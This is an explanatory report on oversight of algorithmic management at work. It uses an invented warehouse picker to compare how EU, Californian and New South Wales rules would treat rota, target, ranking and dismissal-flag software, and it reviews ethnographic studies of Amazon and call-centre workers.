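# Oversight of AI that schedules, paces and monitors workers

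## Managing work and deciding about people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job: assigning work, scheduling it, pacing it, monitoring it, or evaluating the people who do it. The software may or may not use artificial intelligence. Lee and colleagues coined the term in 2015 to describe how ride-hailing firms such as Uber manage a workforce without ordinary supervisors. Employers have since adopted the practice in warehouses, shops, hotels and hospitals.

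Many laws on AI at work are strictest about software that helps to hire, promote or dismiss a particular person. They put lighter rules, or none, on software that an employer presents as a way of organising work, such as a rota program or a productivity tracker. It is unclear whether most of the harm to workers comes from the more strictly regulated software.

### What the software does

Definitions of algorithmic management vary in breadth. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, defines it as software that fully or partly automates tasks human managers traditionally did. *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* (Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the use of computer-programmed procedures to coordinate labour in an organisation. *Regulating AI at Work*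 (2026), by the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, uses a broader definition that includes collecting any information, "whether identifiable or not", to organise, monitor or evaluate work, and using it to support or automate decisions about working conditions.

Many of these tools are simple. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, distinguishes rule-based systems, which follow fixed if-then instructions, from AI systems, which find patterns in data and make predictions. It counts both as algorithmic management. The difference may not matter much to the worker, since both can produce the same schedule.

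The functions roughly follow the order of a working day. Scheduling sets who works when. In just-in-time scheduling, an employer sets and changes shifts at short notice to follow forecast or actual demand. Task allocation assigns each job to a particular worker. Pace-setting determines how fast the worker must do it, through a target, a machine or a countdown on a screen. Electronic performance monitoring automatically records what workers do, how fast and how well, and evaluation turns those records into a score, rating or rank. Decisions about pay and discipline then lead to bonuses, extra hours, warnings or dismissal.

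Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, group these functions into direction, evaluation and discipline. Employers direct workers by restricting what they can do and recommending what they should do, evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and discipline them by replacing or rewarding them. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker (2021), in *Algorithms as work designers*, list monitoring, goal setting, performance management, scheduling, compensation and job termination, and argue that each one changes the job, including the worker's autonomy and workload.

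Riso and colleagues describe the grouping closest to the lawmakers' distinction. It separates managing people through personnel systems (recruitment, appraisal) from coordinating the work process (task allocation, workflow, performance monitoring), and gives two useful terms. A process-level use is one that the employer presents as organising work, with no stated decision about a particular worker. A person-level decision is a decision about an identified worker's job, such as hiring, pay, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The division is awkward because performance monitoring falls on the process side, although it consists largely of records about individuals. Another typology that Riso and colleagues reproduce groups shift scheduling with CV screening, because both settle who does the work.

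The presence of a human manager does not distinguish the cases either, since most systems keep one. Baiocco and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as software handling the situations its designers foresaw and people handling the rest. But software can also direct the managers, as in the warehouse studies collected in the short review *Algorithmic Management*, where managers encourage or discipline workers when the software prompts them to.

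### What oversight can consist of

Oversight means the duties that a rule places on an employer or a software vendor: notice, risk assessment, consultation, human review, record-keeping and audit. The rule's trigger is the condition that makes those duties apply to a system.

Adams-Prassl sorts several of these duties by where the human stands in relation to the automated loop. Before the loop, the employer informs and consults workers' representatives while it is still choosing and configuring the system. In the loop, a person has to make the decision, which Adams-Prassl would require for every dismissal. After the loop, a worker can obtain written reasons, contest them, get a human review and have an error corrected. Above the loop, the employer assesses each year how the system affects earnings, working time and safety, including the risk of accidents and psychological strain. The employer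 also gives notice throughout, which in Adams-Prassl's version covers the inputs and their weightings, the outputs, the extent of human involvement, and the vendor's name. Adams-Prassl would also ban some practices, such as monitoring in bathrooms.

Human review works for a single decision, where a reviewer can look at one file and judge whether it is right. It does little for a speed target that applies to a whole building, because there is no individual decision to review. Consultation or risk assessment is the better way to check whether such a target is safe for anybody. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution calling for new EU law, reflects this distinction. It requests consultation and explanation for scheduling and task allocation, but a human decision in every case of dismissal, pay or discipline.

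### Four tools and one month

In an invented example, a retail distribution firm runs a warehouse where 80 pickers collect goods from the shelves for delivery to shops. The firm uses four tools.

Tool (a) forecasts demand and writes the rota. If it predicts 38,400 items for a day, and a picker handles 100 items an hour over an eight-hour shift, it schedules 48 people. It publishes the rota two weeks ahead and revises it until the day before.

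Tool (b) is the pick-rate target, which is 100 items an hour for everyone. Handheld scanners log each pick. The target also affects the rota. Raising it to 120 items an hour would cut the number of people needed for the same day to 40, removing eight shifts.

Tool (c) ranks the pickers by reliability and offers extra shifts from the top of the list down. The shifts usually run out at about the thirtieth name. Everyone starts the month with 100 points and loses 10 for declining a changed shift, 5 for arriving late and 10 for a week below the target.

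Tool (d) sends a manager a recommendation to dismiss anyone whose score drops below 60.

Denise, one of the pickers, has a contract for three shifts a week at €14 an hour and normally picks up a fourth. In an ordinary four-week month she earns €1,792.

In the first week the forecast changes and the rota moves her Thursday shift to Saturday. She has nobody to look after her son on Saturday, so she declines the shift and loses the day's pay. Her score is 90, still high enough for an extra shift. In the second week the rota moves one of her starts from nine o'clock to six, and the first bus gets her there twelve minutes late. A supervisor also assigns her to bulky goods, where each pick takes longer, and she averages 91 items an hour. Her score falls to 75 and her rank to fifty-first. In the third week, still on bulky goods, she averages 94. Her score falls to 65, and she gets no extra shift.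 By the fourth week she has found some Friday cleaning work to make up for lost income. The rota moves her Wednesday shift to Friday, she declines it, and her score falls to 55. The manager receives her name, her score and a recommendation to dismiss her.

All 45 points she lost came from the rota or the target. She would have finished on 80 if her shifts had not been moved, or on 75 if the target had allowed for bulky goods, and neither score would have triggered the flag. She has also already lost €448, a quarter of her usual pay. Half of that was for two shifts she could not work after the rota moved them, and half was for two extra shifts that the ranking gave to others. The dismissal flag caused none of this loss, and a manager who rejects the recommendation does not restore the pay.

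The figures are made up, but each link has a real counterpart. Eurofound describes how firms running delivery and ride platforms use monitoring data to evaluate, reward or discipline workers, and how that data eventually influences which work they get next. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on Taskrabbit and Upwork whom nobody dismisses, but who stay available for months while client invitations gradually stop, with search rankings and ratings shaping who gets the offers.

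### Three meanings of the line

People who distinguish between managing a process and deciding about a person may have any of three tests in mind. The first is what the employer or vendor says the tool is for. The second is whether the tool uses personal data, meaning information about individuals, and especially whether it engages in profiling, the automated processing of such information to evaluate someone's reliability or performance. The third is how much the tool's output can change one worker's life. The results for the four tools are as follows.

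| Tool | Stated purpose | Data about individuals | Consequence for Denise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Rota | Matching staff to demand | Names and contracted hours only | Two lost shifts, a childcare clash, 25 points |
| (b) Pick-rate target | Keeping goods moving | None in the target; scanner logs for each picker | Harder work, 20 points |
| (c) Reliability ranking | Filling extra shifts | Yes, a profile of each picker | Two lost shifts |
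| (d) Dismissal flag | Deciding whether to keep someone | Yes, the same profile | Possible loss of her job |

Only the dismissal flag gets the same result under all three tests. The rota counts as harmless under the purpose test and very nearly does under the data test, yet it cost Denise as much money as the ranking did. The ranking clearly fails the data test, but a firm can place it on the process side by describing it as a way of filling shifts.

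Stated purpose is a weak test because the regulated party writes the description. The European Parliament also noted that algorithmic management frequently comes as part of older software, so employers often have no separate product to describe.

The data test is harder to argue around, and existing privacy law supports it. But employers can put pressure on workers without using their personal data. The firm could set its target from the building's totals, and every picker would still have to meet it. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can satisfy data-protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. Adams-Prassl lists anonymous data and collective harm among the gaps in data-protection law.

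The same test can also be too broad. BT, the British telecommunications company, built an algorithm to assign repair jobs to its mobile engineers. Matching jobs to engineers more accurately requires information about the engineers. But BT designed the system with their input, and according to Adams-Prassl, it cut costs while leaving them a say in their schedules.

Judging a system by its consequences seems the most direct test, but it is the hardest to apply in advance. The consequences depend on the settings and the worker as well as the software. The same rota program would have done Denise no harm if it had been set to make no changes within two weeks of a shift, and a student with free weekends might be glad of the Saturday. A test based on serious effects on one person can also miss a small effect on all 80 workers, such as a target that leaves everyone slightly more tired.

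### Harm, and two ways to fail

Any judgement about the line between managing work and deciding about people needs a list of harms that does not assume the answer. Riso and colleagues organise their review by job quality: skills, autonomy and social support; working time; physical and psychological health; and prospects, security and earnings. Kellogg and colleagues add what workers report under algorithmic control, including surveillance, discrimination, precarity and stress. Most of these concerns fall under six kinds of harm.

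Loss of income includes unpredictable pay as well as lower pay. Harm to health includes injury, exhaustion and lost sleep. Harm to family life means being unable to plan care or time together, as with Denise's Saturday. Loss of autonomy means having no say over how or when to do the work. Discrimination can arise even if no one enters a protected trait into the system. Late changes to the rota, for example, fall hardest on people looking after children, who are more often women. Dismissal is the most serious single event on the list, which is the best reason for giving it the strictest rules. It is also the rarest for any one worker, while the rota changes every week.

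A trigger can then fail by leaving out uses that harm workers about as badly as the ones it covers, or by catching uses that seldom harm anyone. In the second case, a small firm spends money assessing and documenting a harmless rota, and an inspector who reads that assessment has less time for the next one. According to the European Parliament resolution, 64 per cent of small and medium-sized firms name regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens as their biggest problem. Judging a trigger therefore requires knowing how often each kind of use does serious harm, and whether the trigger separates harmful uses from harmless ones better than another trigger would. A single example of a ruinous rota program or an innocuous ranking is not enough.

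The software may not be the cause of these harms. A supervisor with a telephone and a paper rota could have moved Denise's shifts, and foremen set piece rates with stopwatches long before scanners existed. Baiocco and colleagues treat algorithmic management as a continuation of that older scientific management. In their account, it greatly increases an employer's ability to control work, but its results in ordinary workplaces depend crucially on existing practices and institutions. If short notice harms workers whether a person or software writes the rota, a rule about short notice would address the harm more directly than a rule about software. The case for overseeing the software is strongest where it makes a harmful practice cheaper, faster or harder to contest than a human manager could.

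## Where laws and proposals draw the line

Denise's employer would owe different duties for the same four tools in Hamburg, Los Angeles and Sydney, and the difference often depends on a single word in the legal text. Most legislatures require oversight of decisions about a person, though a few require it for the pace or safety of the work itself.

### Decisions that software takes alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers employers who process personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

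This right applies only when software makes a decision about a particular worker, no person who could have decided otherwise reviews the case, and the effect is serious. Dismissal counts as a serious effect because it ends a contract, and European data-protection authorities have named the denial of an employment opportunity as another example.

Even then, the employer may go ahead if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the worker has explicitly consented. If the employer relies on the contract or on consent, the worker can ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the outcome. The European Parliament objects to consent as a ground for automated monitoring or decision-making at work, because workers can seldom refuse their employer freely.

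Denise could make little use of Article 22. The pick-rate target is not a decision about her. The dismissal flag goes to a manager, and if the manager really considers it, the decision is not solely automated. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA ruling that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when someone else relies heavily on it. Her best case concerns the reliability ranking, which profiles her and allocates extra shifts without human review. That cost her €224 in a month, though it is arguable whether such a loss is significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

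The rest of the GDPR applies wherever the tools process names, hours or scanner logs. It requires a lawful basis and limits what the employer may collect. But Pape (2026) points out in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the regulation leaves room for interpretation about whether and when an employer may monitor staff in particular ways.

### The AI Act's list of uses

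The EU's AI Act of 2024 works from a list. A high-risk system is an AI system in one of the categories to which the Act attaches its heavier duties, and point 4 of Annex III lists the employment uses. Point 4(a) covers recruitment. Point 4(b) covers people already at work, and it takes in AI systems intended for any of the following:

- making decisions that affect the terms of a work relationship;
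- deciding on promotion or termination;
- allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics;
- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour.

Most of the resulting duties fall on the vendor, who must manage risks, check data quality, keep documentation and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The employer has far fewer duties, which Pape reduces to informing workers before use and ensuring human oversight.

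These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, because an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Systems already on the market by that date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a warehouse could keep an old ranking tool for years without meeting the duties.

The clearest guide to point 4(b) is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May. It still appeared to be a draft in early December, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

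The Commission reads the list broadly in several places. A "decision" includes one that a manager formally makes while relying significantly on the system's output. Adding a human reviewer therefore does not take a system off the list, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a human genuinely makes the decision. The Commission also reads "monitor and evaluate" as alternatives, so systematic monitoring is enough to put a system on the list, whether or not it affects pay or hours. On this reading, an AI system that automatically rates workers on deliveries per hour is high-risk. So is much other productivity tracking, which vendors tend to present as process management.

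One of the Commission's examples closely resembles Denise's reliability ranking. A retail or logistics company uses AI to assign shifts, rest periods and on-call windows. The system ranks workers for every slot using data such as punctuality, no-shows, customer or manager ratings and how often each worker accepts an offered shift. It gives the best performers the most important shifts and moves workers down the ranking for declining a "priority" offer. The Commission classifies it as high-risk because it evaluates behaviour and its results affect pay. The same goes for a law firm's tool that assigns client work according to associates' billing hours and responsiveness to emails.

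On the other side are tools that the Commission regards as logistics or support:

- a courier company's system that tracks parcels and reports a wrong label or route only to the employee in charge;
- a desk-booking tool for a hybrid office;
- a travel planner whose suggestions staff can decline;
- a delivery app's tips about busy areas, where couriers lose nothing by ignoring them and the platform keeps no record of who did.

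In the parcel and delivery-app examples, classification depends on what can happen to the worker afterwards. The parcel system monitors work quite closely, but no information about the employee's mistakes reaches a manager. If the company added a weekly error report for supervisors, the software would probably become high-risk.

The draft also leaves out systems that an employer uses only for medical or safety reasons, or to protect property. This could become a large loophole. A camera system bought to prevent theft in a warehouse also records who is standing still, and an inspector would have to find out whether anyone uses the footage to monitor workers.

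### Where a demand-only rota falls

The Commission gives no example of a rota driven only by demand forecasts. The forecast and the headcount of 48 that follows from it are not about any person and seem to fall outside point 4(b).

Assigning individual workers to shifts is harder to classify. It hardly counts as allocation by behaviour or traits, since the Commission excludes allocation by neutral, external criteria tied to the job, such as a forklift permit, distance from a delivery address, or the availability that workers enter themselves. Contracted hours seem to be a similar criterion.

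The rota might still count as a decision about the terms of the work relationship. The Commission includes working-time arrangements among those terms and gives "a significant change to regular working hours" as an example. It excludes ordinary operational adjustments, such as moving a lunch break within a shift. Moving Denise's Thursday shift to Saturday falls between these two examples. One such move is probably not significant, but three changes in a month, two of which cost her a day's pay, could fairly be called significant.

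The most likely reading is that software that schedules shifts from demand alone is on the list only if the vendor intends it to change an agreed shift pattern, not just fill shifts within it. But the vendor has to classify the product before selling it, when nobody knows how often a particular warehouse will use it to change a particular worker's shifts.

Availability is also a less neutral criterion than a forklift permit, since assigning shifts by availability will tend to leave parents of young children with fewer shifts.

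The rota could instead be classified as high-risk as part of a larger system. The Commission treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, so that vendors cannot avoid the rules by splitting a product into parts. In Denise's warehouse, changes to the rota lead her to decline shifts, which lowers her score, and the score triggers the flag. If all four tools used AI and came as one suite, there would be a strong argument for classifying the whole suite as high-risk. A rota from a separate vendor might not be covered, even if it affected Denise in the same way, because the Commission excludes functions that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to a high-risk purpose.

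### The exemptions and the profiling rule

Under Article 6(3), a vendor can exempt a system on the list if the vendor itself judges that the system does no more than one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

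The Commission wants these conditions read narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is procedural, but scoring or ranking them is not. Its workplace examples of exempt tools include one that compiles monthly attendance reports from employees' timekeeping entries, because it doesn't score or flag anyone, and a writing assistant that polishes promotion reports after managers have settled the ratings. A tool that schedules job interviews is also exempt because it is purely logistical. A vendor of rota software might cite that example, but rotas can determine workers' wages, unlike interview slots.

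A listed system that profiles people cannot use the exemption and is always high-risk, even if its task is narrow. The Commission uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, and whether a system meets it usually depends on whether the system is meant to evaluate the person. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but it becomes profiling if the employer draws conclusions about them from the grouping.

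The profiling rule stops the vendor of a listed system from taking it off the list, but it doesn't add systems to the list. Denise's rota uses names and contracted hours but doesn't evaluate anyone, so it is not profiling. If the vendor added a prediction of which pickers were likely to miss a Saturday shift, so that the warehouse could overbook, that would be profiling.

### Software that is not AI

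All of this applies only if the software is AI. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. Commission guidelines from 2025 also exclude some long-established optimisation methods and very simple statistical forecasts, which may be most of what many rota programs use.

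Denise's reliability score falls by fixed amounts, and the system recommends dismissing her when it reaches a fixed threshold. Because neither step involves inference, the ranking and the dismissal flag would probably fall outside the AI Act, although they are the two tools that rate her and put her job at risk. The demand forecast is more likely to count as AI, but it contains no information about her.

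If the vendor had instead trained a model on past dismissals, and the model had produced the same scores, the Act would cover the ranking and the flag. Denise would be slightly worse off, because she can at least work out where her 45 lost points went under the current tool. An employer who wants to avoid the Act's duties has a reason to prefer the cruder tool. Aloisi and De Stefano identify this as a gap in the Act, and it may be a wide one, because algorithmic management often comes inside older software.

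### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, whether or not their software counts as AI. Its duties apply to automated monitoring systems and to systems that take or support decisions significantly affecting the people who work through the platform. These include decisions about account suspension, access to assignments, how the platform organises them, earnings, safety and working time. A system that schedules these workers according to demand would easily qualify.

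The duties in the EU's Platform Work Directive become stricter as the stakes rise. Platforms must tell workers which systems they use and the main parameters those systems rely on. At least every two years, they must also evaluate the systems' effects on working conditions, with workers' representatives taking part. Only a human may decide to suspend or terminate an account. For platform workers who are employees, the directive also requires platforms to assess risks to safety and mental health, and it forbids using the systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. That ban covers work pace even when no decision has been made about an individual worker.

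The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* calls these the EU's first algorithmic-transparency duties. Member states had until the start of December 2026 to write them into national law, and the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). A warehouse picker with an ordinary employment contract gets none of these rights.

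### Colorado and California

Colorado's 2024 AI law popularized the phrase "consequential decision" among American drafters. It means a decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a person gets certain important things, including employment and employment opportunities. The law covered a system if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making one, even if a human signed off at the end. A pick-rate target for a whole building is plainly not an "employment opportunity", but it is arguable whether an extra Friday shift is one. Lawmakers have since postponed and revisited the statute, so the 2024 wording is more useful as a drafting model than as a guide to what Colorado employers must do today.

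California's privacy regulator issued rules on automated decision-making that took effect in January 2026. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the duties on significant decisions. The rules resemble Colorado's model but differ in two ways that have opposite effects.

The California rules count allocating or assigning work to employees as a significant decision, alongside hiring, pay, promotion and termination. Unlike the EU's AI Act, they do not require the allocation to be based on behaviour or traits. But they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer is not covered if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

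Denise's rota might therefore come under the California rules if the software publishes it with nobody checking, while the dismissal flag falls outside them if her manager reviews it properly. The AI Act would tend to cover the flag but not the rota, assuming that both tools were AI. Businesses covered by the California rules have to give notice before use, explain the decision on request, and in some cases offer an opt-out. The regulator relaxed the opt-out requirement for work allocation, provided that the tool works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. This is sensible, since it is hard to see how one picker could opt out of a rota that covers 80.

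### Rules about the work itself

Some legislatures regulate how employers pace workers, whatever software they use. California's warehouse quota law, which took effect in 2022, defines a quota as a standard requiring a worker to perform at a set speed, or to handle a set amount in a set time, or risk adverse action by the employer. The employer must give each worker a written description of every quota and the possible consequences of missing it. Workers do not have to meet a quota that prevents them from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or complying with safety law. A worker who believes a quota has done this can request 90 days of their own speed data. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws.

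This kind of rule applies the same way whether a supervisor, a spreadsheet or a neural network set the rate of 100 items an hour. The threat of punishment is still part of the definition, but the rule applies before anyone is punished. California's law covers only employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, so Denise's site, with its 80 pickers, could well be too small.

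In early 2026 the parliament of New South Wales, Australia, passed an amendment to the state's work health and safety law on "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI, automation, online platforms and software. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that allocating work through such a system does not put workers' health and safety at risk. It must consider whether the system leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive surveillance or discrimination. Union officials with entry permits gain a right to inspect a system when they suspect a breach.

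The broadest trigger is the use of software to allocate work, which covers nearly every employer with a rota program. The standard keeps the duty manageable because it requires little of a corner shop whose rota causes no strain and much more of a warehouse with a punishing target. But the law sets no figure for an excessive workload, so an employer may not know where the limit is until an inspector or a court decides.

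The table shows roughly how the four tools would fare. The second AI Act row assumes that the ranking and the flag are fixed point systems, as in the example.

| Rule | (a) Rota | (b) Pick-rate target | (c) Reliability ranking | (d) Dismissal flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Doubtful | No | Possibly | Only if the manager rubber-stamps it |
| AI Act, if every tool uses AI | Unclear | Not the target; yes for software that rates pickers | Yes | Yes |
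| AI Act, tools as described | Unclear | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Platform Work Directive, if Denise worked through an app | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California privacy rules | If nobody checks it | No | If nobody checks it | Not if the manager really reviews it |
| California quota law | No | Yes, above the size limit | No | Only where it punishes an unlawful quota |
| New South Wales | If it endangers health | If it endangers health | If it endangers health | Mainly through the metrics behind it |

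### The case for a narrow trigger

The best argument for a narrow trigger is that it directs limited human attention to the decisions where mistakes are hardest to undo. If the warehouse runs six days a week, 48 pickers a day makes 1,152 shift assignments in four weeks. Nobody can review each one carefully, but a manager can read the two or three dismissal recommendations made in that time. Dismissal is also easy to recognise, because it happens to a named person on a particular date and both sides know it has happened.

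A broad trigger could also burden many firms. Aloisi and De Stefano report an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey in which 42 per cent of the EU's small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms said they already used AI or algorithmic management. A trigger that covered every such use would bring all of that 42 per cent under the rules at once. The Commission defends the AI Act's closed list on similar grounds, saying it spares most AI systems in the listed areas unnecessary burdens. In Pape's account, BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine bargaining between employers and unions.

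In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 7, which would have required employers to give workers written notice before using automated systems for employment-related decisions. The bill defined these to include schedules, job tasks, productivity requirements and workplace safety as well as hiring and firing. It would also have prohibited employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom agreed that such systems can harm workers, but objected that the bill imposed notice duties on businesses using even the most innocuous tools and did not target particular misuses. He also said the state should first see how its new privacy rules worked.

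Newsom's objection to the bill's notice requirement is reasonable, because a worker who receives notices about the rota program, the payroll system and the holiday calendar will soon stop reading them. The objection is weaker against the bill's restrictions on automated discipline and dismissal, which were already narrow.

Other laws may deal better with the harms that an AI rule with a narrow trigger misses. Pape notes that the EU's framework directive on occupational safety already requires employers to protect workers' health in every aspect related to work, which includes work pace. Some American cities regulate late shift changes directly through predictable-scheduling laws. If those laws worked well, a separate AI rule for rotas would mostly add paperwork.

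The claim that a narrow trigger is clear is less convincing. The Commission needed 24 numbered paragraphs and pages of examples to explain point 4(b), and it is still unclear whether the point covers rotas driven by demand forecasts, which must be among the most ordinary products on the market.

### The case against it

According to Aloisi and De Stefano, the Platform Work Directive has the right safeguards but covers too few workers, the AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI, and the GDPR protects personal data but was not designed to give workers collective oversight of the technology that shapes their jobs. They want the same minimum rights across sectors and technologies. Employers would assess risks to equality, health and safety, autonomy and collective rights before introducing a system and throughout its use. They would have to suspend a harmful system, and they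 would remain responsible for software bought from a vendor. Workers' representatives would bargain over the system's introduction and design, since hearing about it shortly before installation gives them no real influence.

Their own proposal also has a threshold problem. It would give workers the right to know which data and criteria shape "consequential decisions", but it is unclear whether a rota counts as one.

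Adams-Prassl deals with this more directly in the 2023 blueprint for regulating algorithmic management that he wrote with four co-authors, and in his later work. He keeps the scope of regulation wide but varies the duties, so that only dismissal requires a human decision every time. This addresses the point about 1,152 shift assignments, because a yearly assessment of the rota program is one task, however many shifts the program assigns. A small firm with a harmless rota would still have to do the assessment, though it ought to be short.

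The most persuasive objection to a narrow trigger, such as dismissal, may be that oversight starts too late to change much. Denise had already lost her pay by the time the software recommended dismissing her, and a conscientious reviewer would have found every entry in her file accurate.

If having a human reviewer exempts a tool from the California rules, employers will add reviewers, some of whom will do very little. Vendors will likewise sell tools that run on fixed rules if that keeps them outside the AI Act. Any legal trigger, even a broad one, will lead to some avoidance, but an employer cannot avoid a quota law by changing software.

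### The Quality Jobs Act

The EU may soon change its rules on algorithmic management. The European Parliament asked for a directive on the subject in December 2025. In a letter quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work, European Commission keeps its intentions vague*, the Commission repeated its commitment to respond with a legislative act, subject to proportionality and the results of consulting employers and unions. The proposal is to be part of a Quality Jobs Act, which also deals with subcontracting, health and safety, and the digital and green transitions.

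The second round of consultation ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation wants legislation on a "human in control" principle, according to Pape, while BusinessEurope argues that job quality in Europe is generally good already. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, notes that the Commission has not confirmed whether it will propose one directive or several. At the end of November the Commission had not adopted the proposal, but Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president in charge, hoped it would do so in early December. Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to negotiate the text.

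In *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), the European Commission says its aims for algorithmic management are more transparent and human-centred automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring. It does not mention rotas or work pace in either aim. The health and safety part of the package includes psychosocial hazards, and a limit on work pace could end up there without any reference to algorithms.

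## Ethnographies of work under algorithmic management

Most of the laws above treat a rota or a pick-rate target as a way of organising work and contain little about how it affects workers. Researchers have tried to learn about these effects by interviewing workers at length and reading their online forums, and a few writers have taken the jobs themselves.

Fieldwork of this kind is good at showing how a tool affects people from hour to hour, including details nobody would think to put in a questionnaire, but it cannot show how common those details are. It also rarely shows what the same job would have been like without the software, because the researcher usually arrives after the employer has installed it.

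Three interview studies give the closest view of ordinary employees. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is a two-year study of Amazon's American warehouses. Cheon read three worker-run online communities, at times for twenty hours a week, and interviewed 16 members for an average of 81 minutes each. *Prime suspect* (Vallas, Johnston and Mommadova, 2022) draws on interviews with 46 Amazon warehouse workers from around the United States. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews in 2022 and early 2023 with 34 call-centre workers, 22 in Britain and 12 in Greece, who worked for BT or for Teleperformance, a large outsourcing company.

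None of these samples is representative. Cheon had no access to the warehouses, and 13 of the 16 interviewees were in their twenties. Many people Cheon approached refused because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, had no energy left, or suspected that Cheon worked for Amazon. Dencik and colleagues found some of their interviewees through trade unions. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a researcher, but frightened or exhausted people are probably less willing, so it isn't obvious which way the samples are biased.

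### Six mechanisms

The six mechanisms that Kellogg and colleagues identified help describe what the fieldworkers saw. The six can be roughly sorted by whether the employer is organising work or making a decision about a person. Kellogg and colleagues did not sort them this way, but their definitions and examples make it possible.

| Mechanism | What the employer does with the software | Example | Level |
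|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting | Shows workers only some information, or blocks some actions | Couriers can choose only from the shifts and orders that the app displays | Process |
| Recommending | Prompts workers towards the choice the employer prefers | Sales staff get suggestions about which customers to pursue | Process |
| Recording | Logs what workers do in fine detail, often in real time | Trucks transmit speed, idling and braking | Process |
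| Rating | Turns records and reviews into scores, ranks or predictions | A firm merges reviews from managers, colleagues and clients into one score | Either |
| Replacing | Removes workers quickly and finds substitutes | Ride-hailing platforms deactivate drivers with low ratings | Person |
| Rewarding | Gives work, pay or status in return for compliance | Platforms offer more jobs to workers who accept the ones assigned | Either |

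Only replacing is always a decision about an individual worker; rating and rewarding sometimes are. A manager can use a score to coach a team or to decide who gets the next project, and a reward can be a badge on a screen or a bonus. The firm with the merged score used it to make decisions about individuals, giving contractors who scored higher better access to further projects. Denise's reliability ranking affected access to extra shifts in a similar way.

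The process-level mechanisms can still harm workers. Kellogg and colleagues report that one hospital used software to limit when pharmacy assistants could load stock into the dispensing robots, so that people waiting for prescriptions were served sooner. The limit did not involve judging individual assistants, but it made their work more intense. Patients benefited, and a manager without the software might have made the same trade-off.

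A process-level tool can also lead to dismissals it never recommended. A telecommunications company gave its salespeople machine-generated suggestions without showing them the basis for those suggestions. The suggestions often conflicted with the salespeople's own judgment about which customers were worth calling, and they were paid on commission, so they pretended to comply and carried on as before. The company eventually fired many of them.

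### From a scan to a warning

Fieldwork in several industries shows much the same sequence. The employer records what workers do, sets a target based on what it can record, compares workers with the target or with each other, and warns those who fall short.

Amazon's warehouse software starts recording a worker's activity when she scans her badge to log in at a station. She then scans barcodes on items, shelves and containers as she works. The software measures the time between scans and calculates her rate, the number of items she handles in an hour. It also logs any gap that lasts too long as "time off task". Some of the workers Cheon and Erickson interviewed had not known about any of this when they started. One found out in his first week, when managers told him how many packages he had done and he wondered how they knew.

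According to workers' posts, a newly hired picker has to pick more than 200 items an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and 420 in the busiest season, or about one every nine seconds. Denise's invented target of 100 was mild by comparison, although she has to walk, while robots bring the shelves to many Amazon pickers.

A screen at the station displays the worker's current rate throughout the shift. One interviewee said that reaching 99.6 per cent of the target still counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse. Workers also have to account for any time off task longer than about three to five minutes. If the manager believes the explanation, the gap is cleared. Otherwise, the manager can give a verbal warning and escalate from there. One worker said that more than two hours of recorded time off task meant immediate dismissal. These accounts date from 2020 to 2022 and describe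 the rules as workers understood them. Amazon may have written the rules differently or changed them since.

The sequence is older than Amazon's current equipment. Kellogg and colleagues describe a 2012 account of a large warehouse where data from a handheld scanner fed into a score for each worker. Lateness counted towards the score, as did searching a bin that didn't hold the right item, which the worker had little control over. A persistently low score triggered an alert to a manager.

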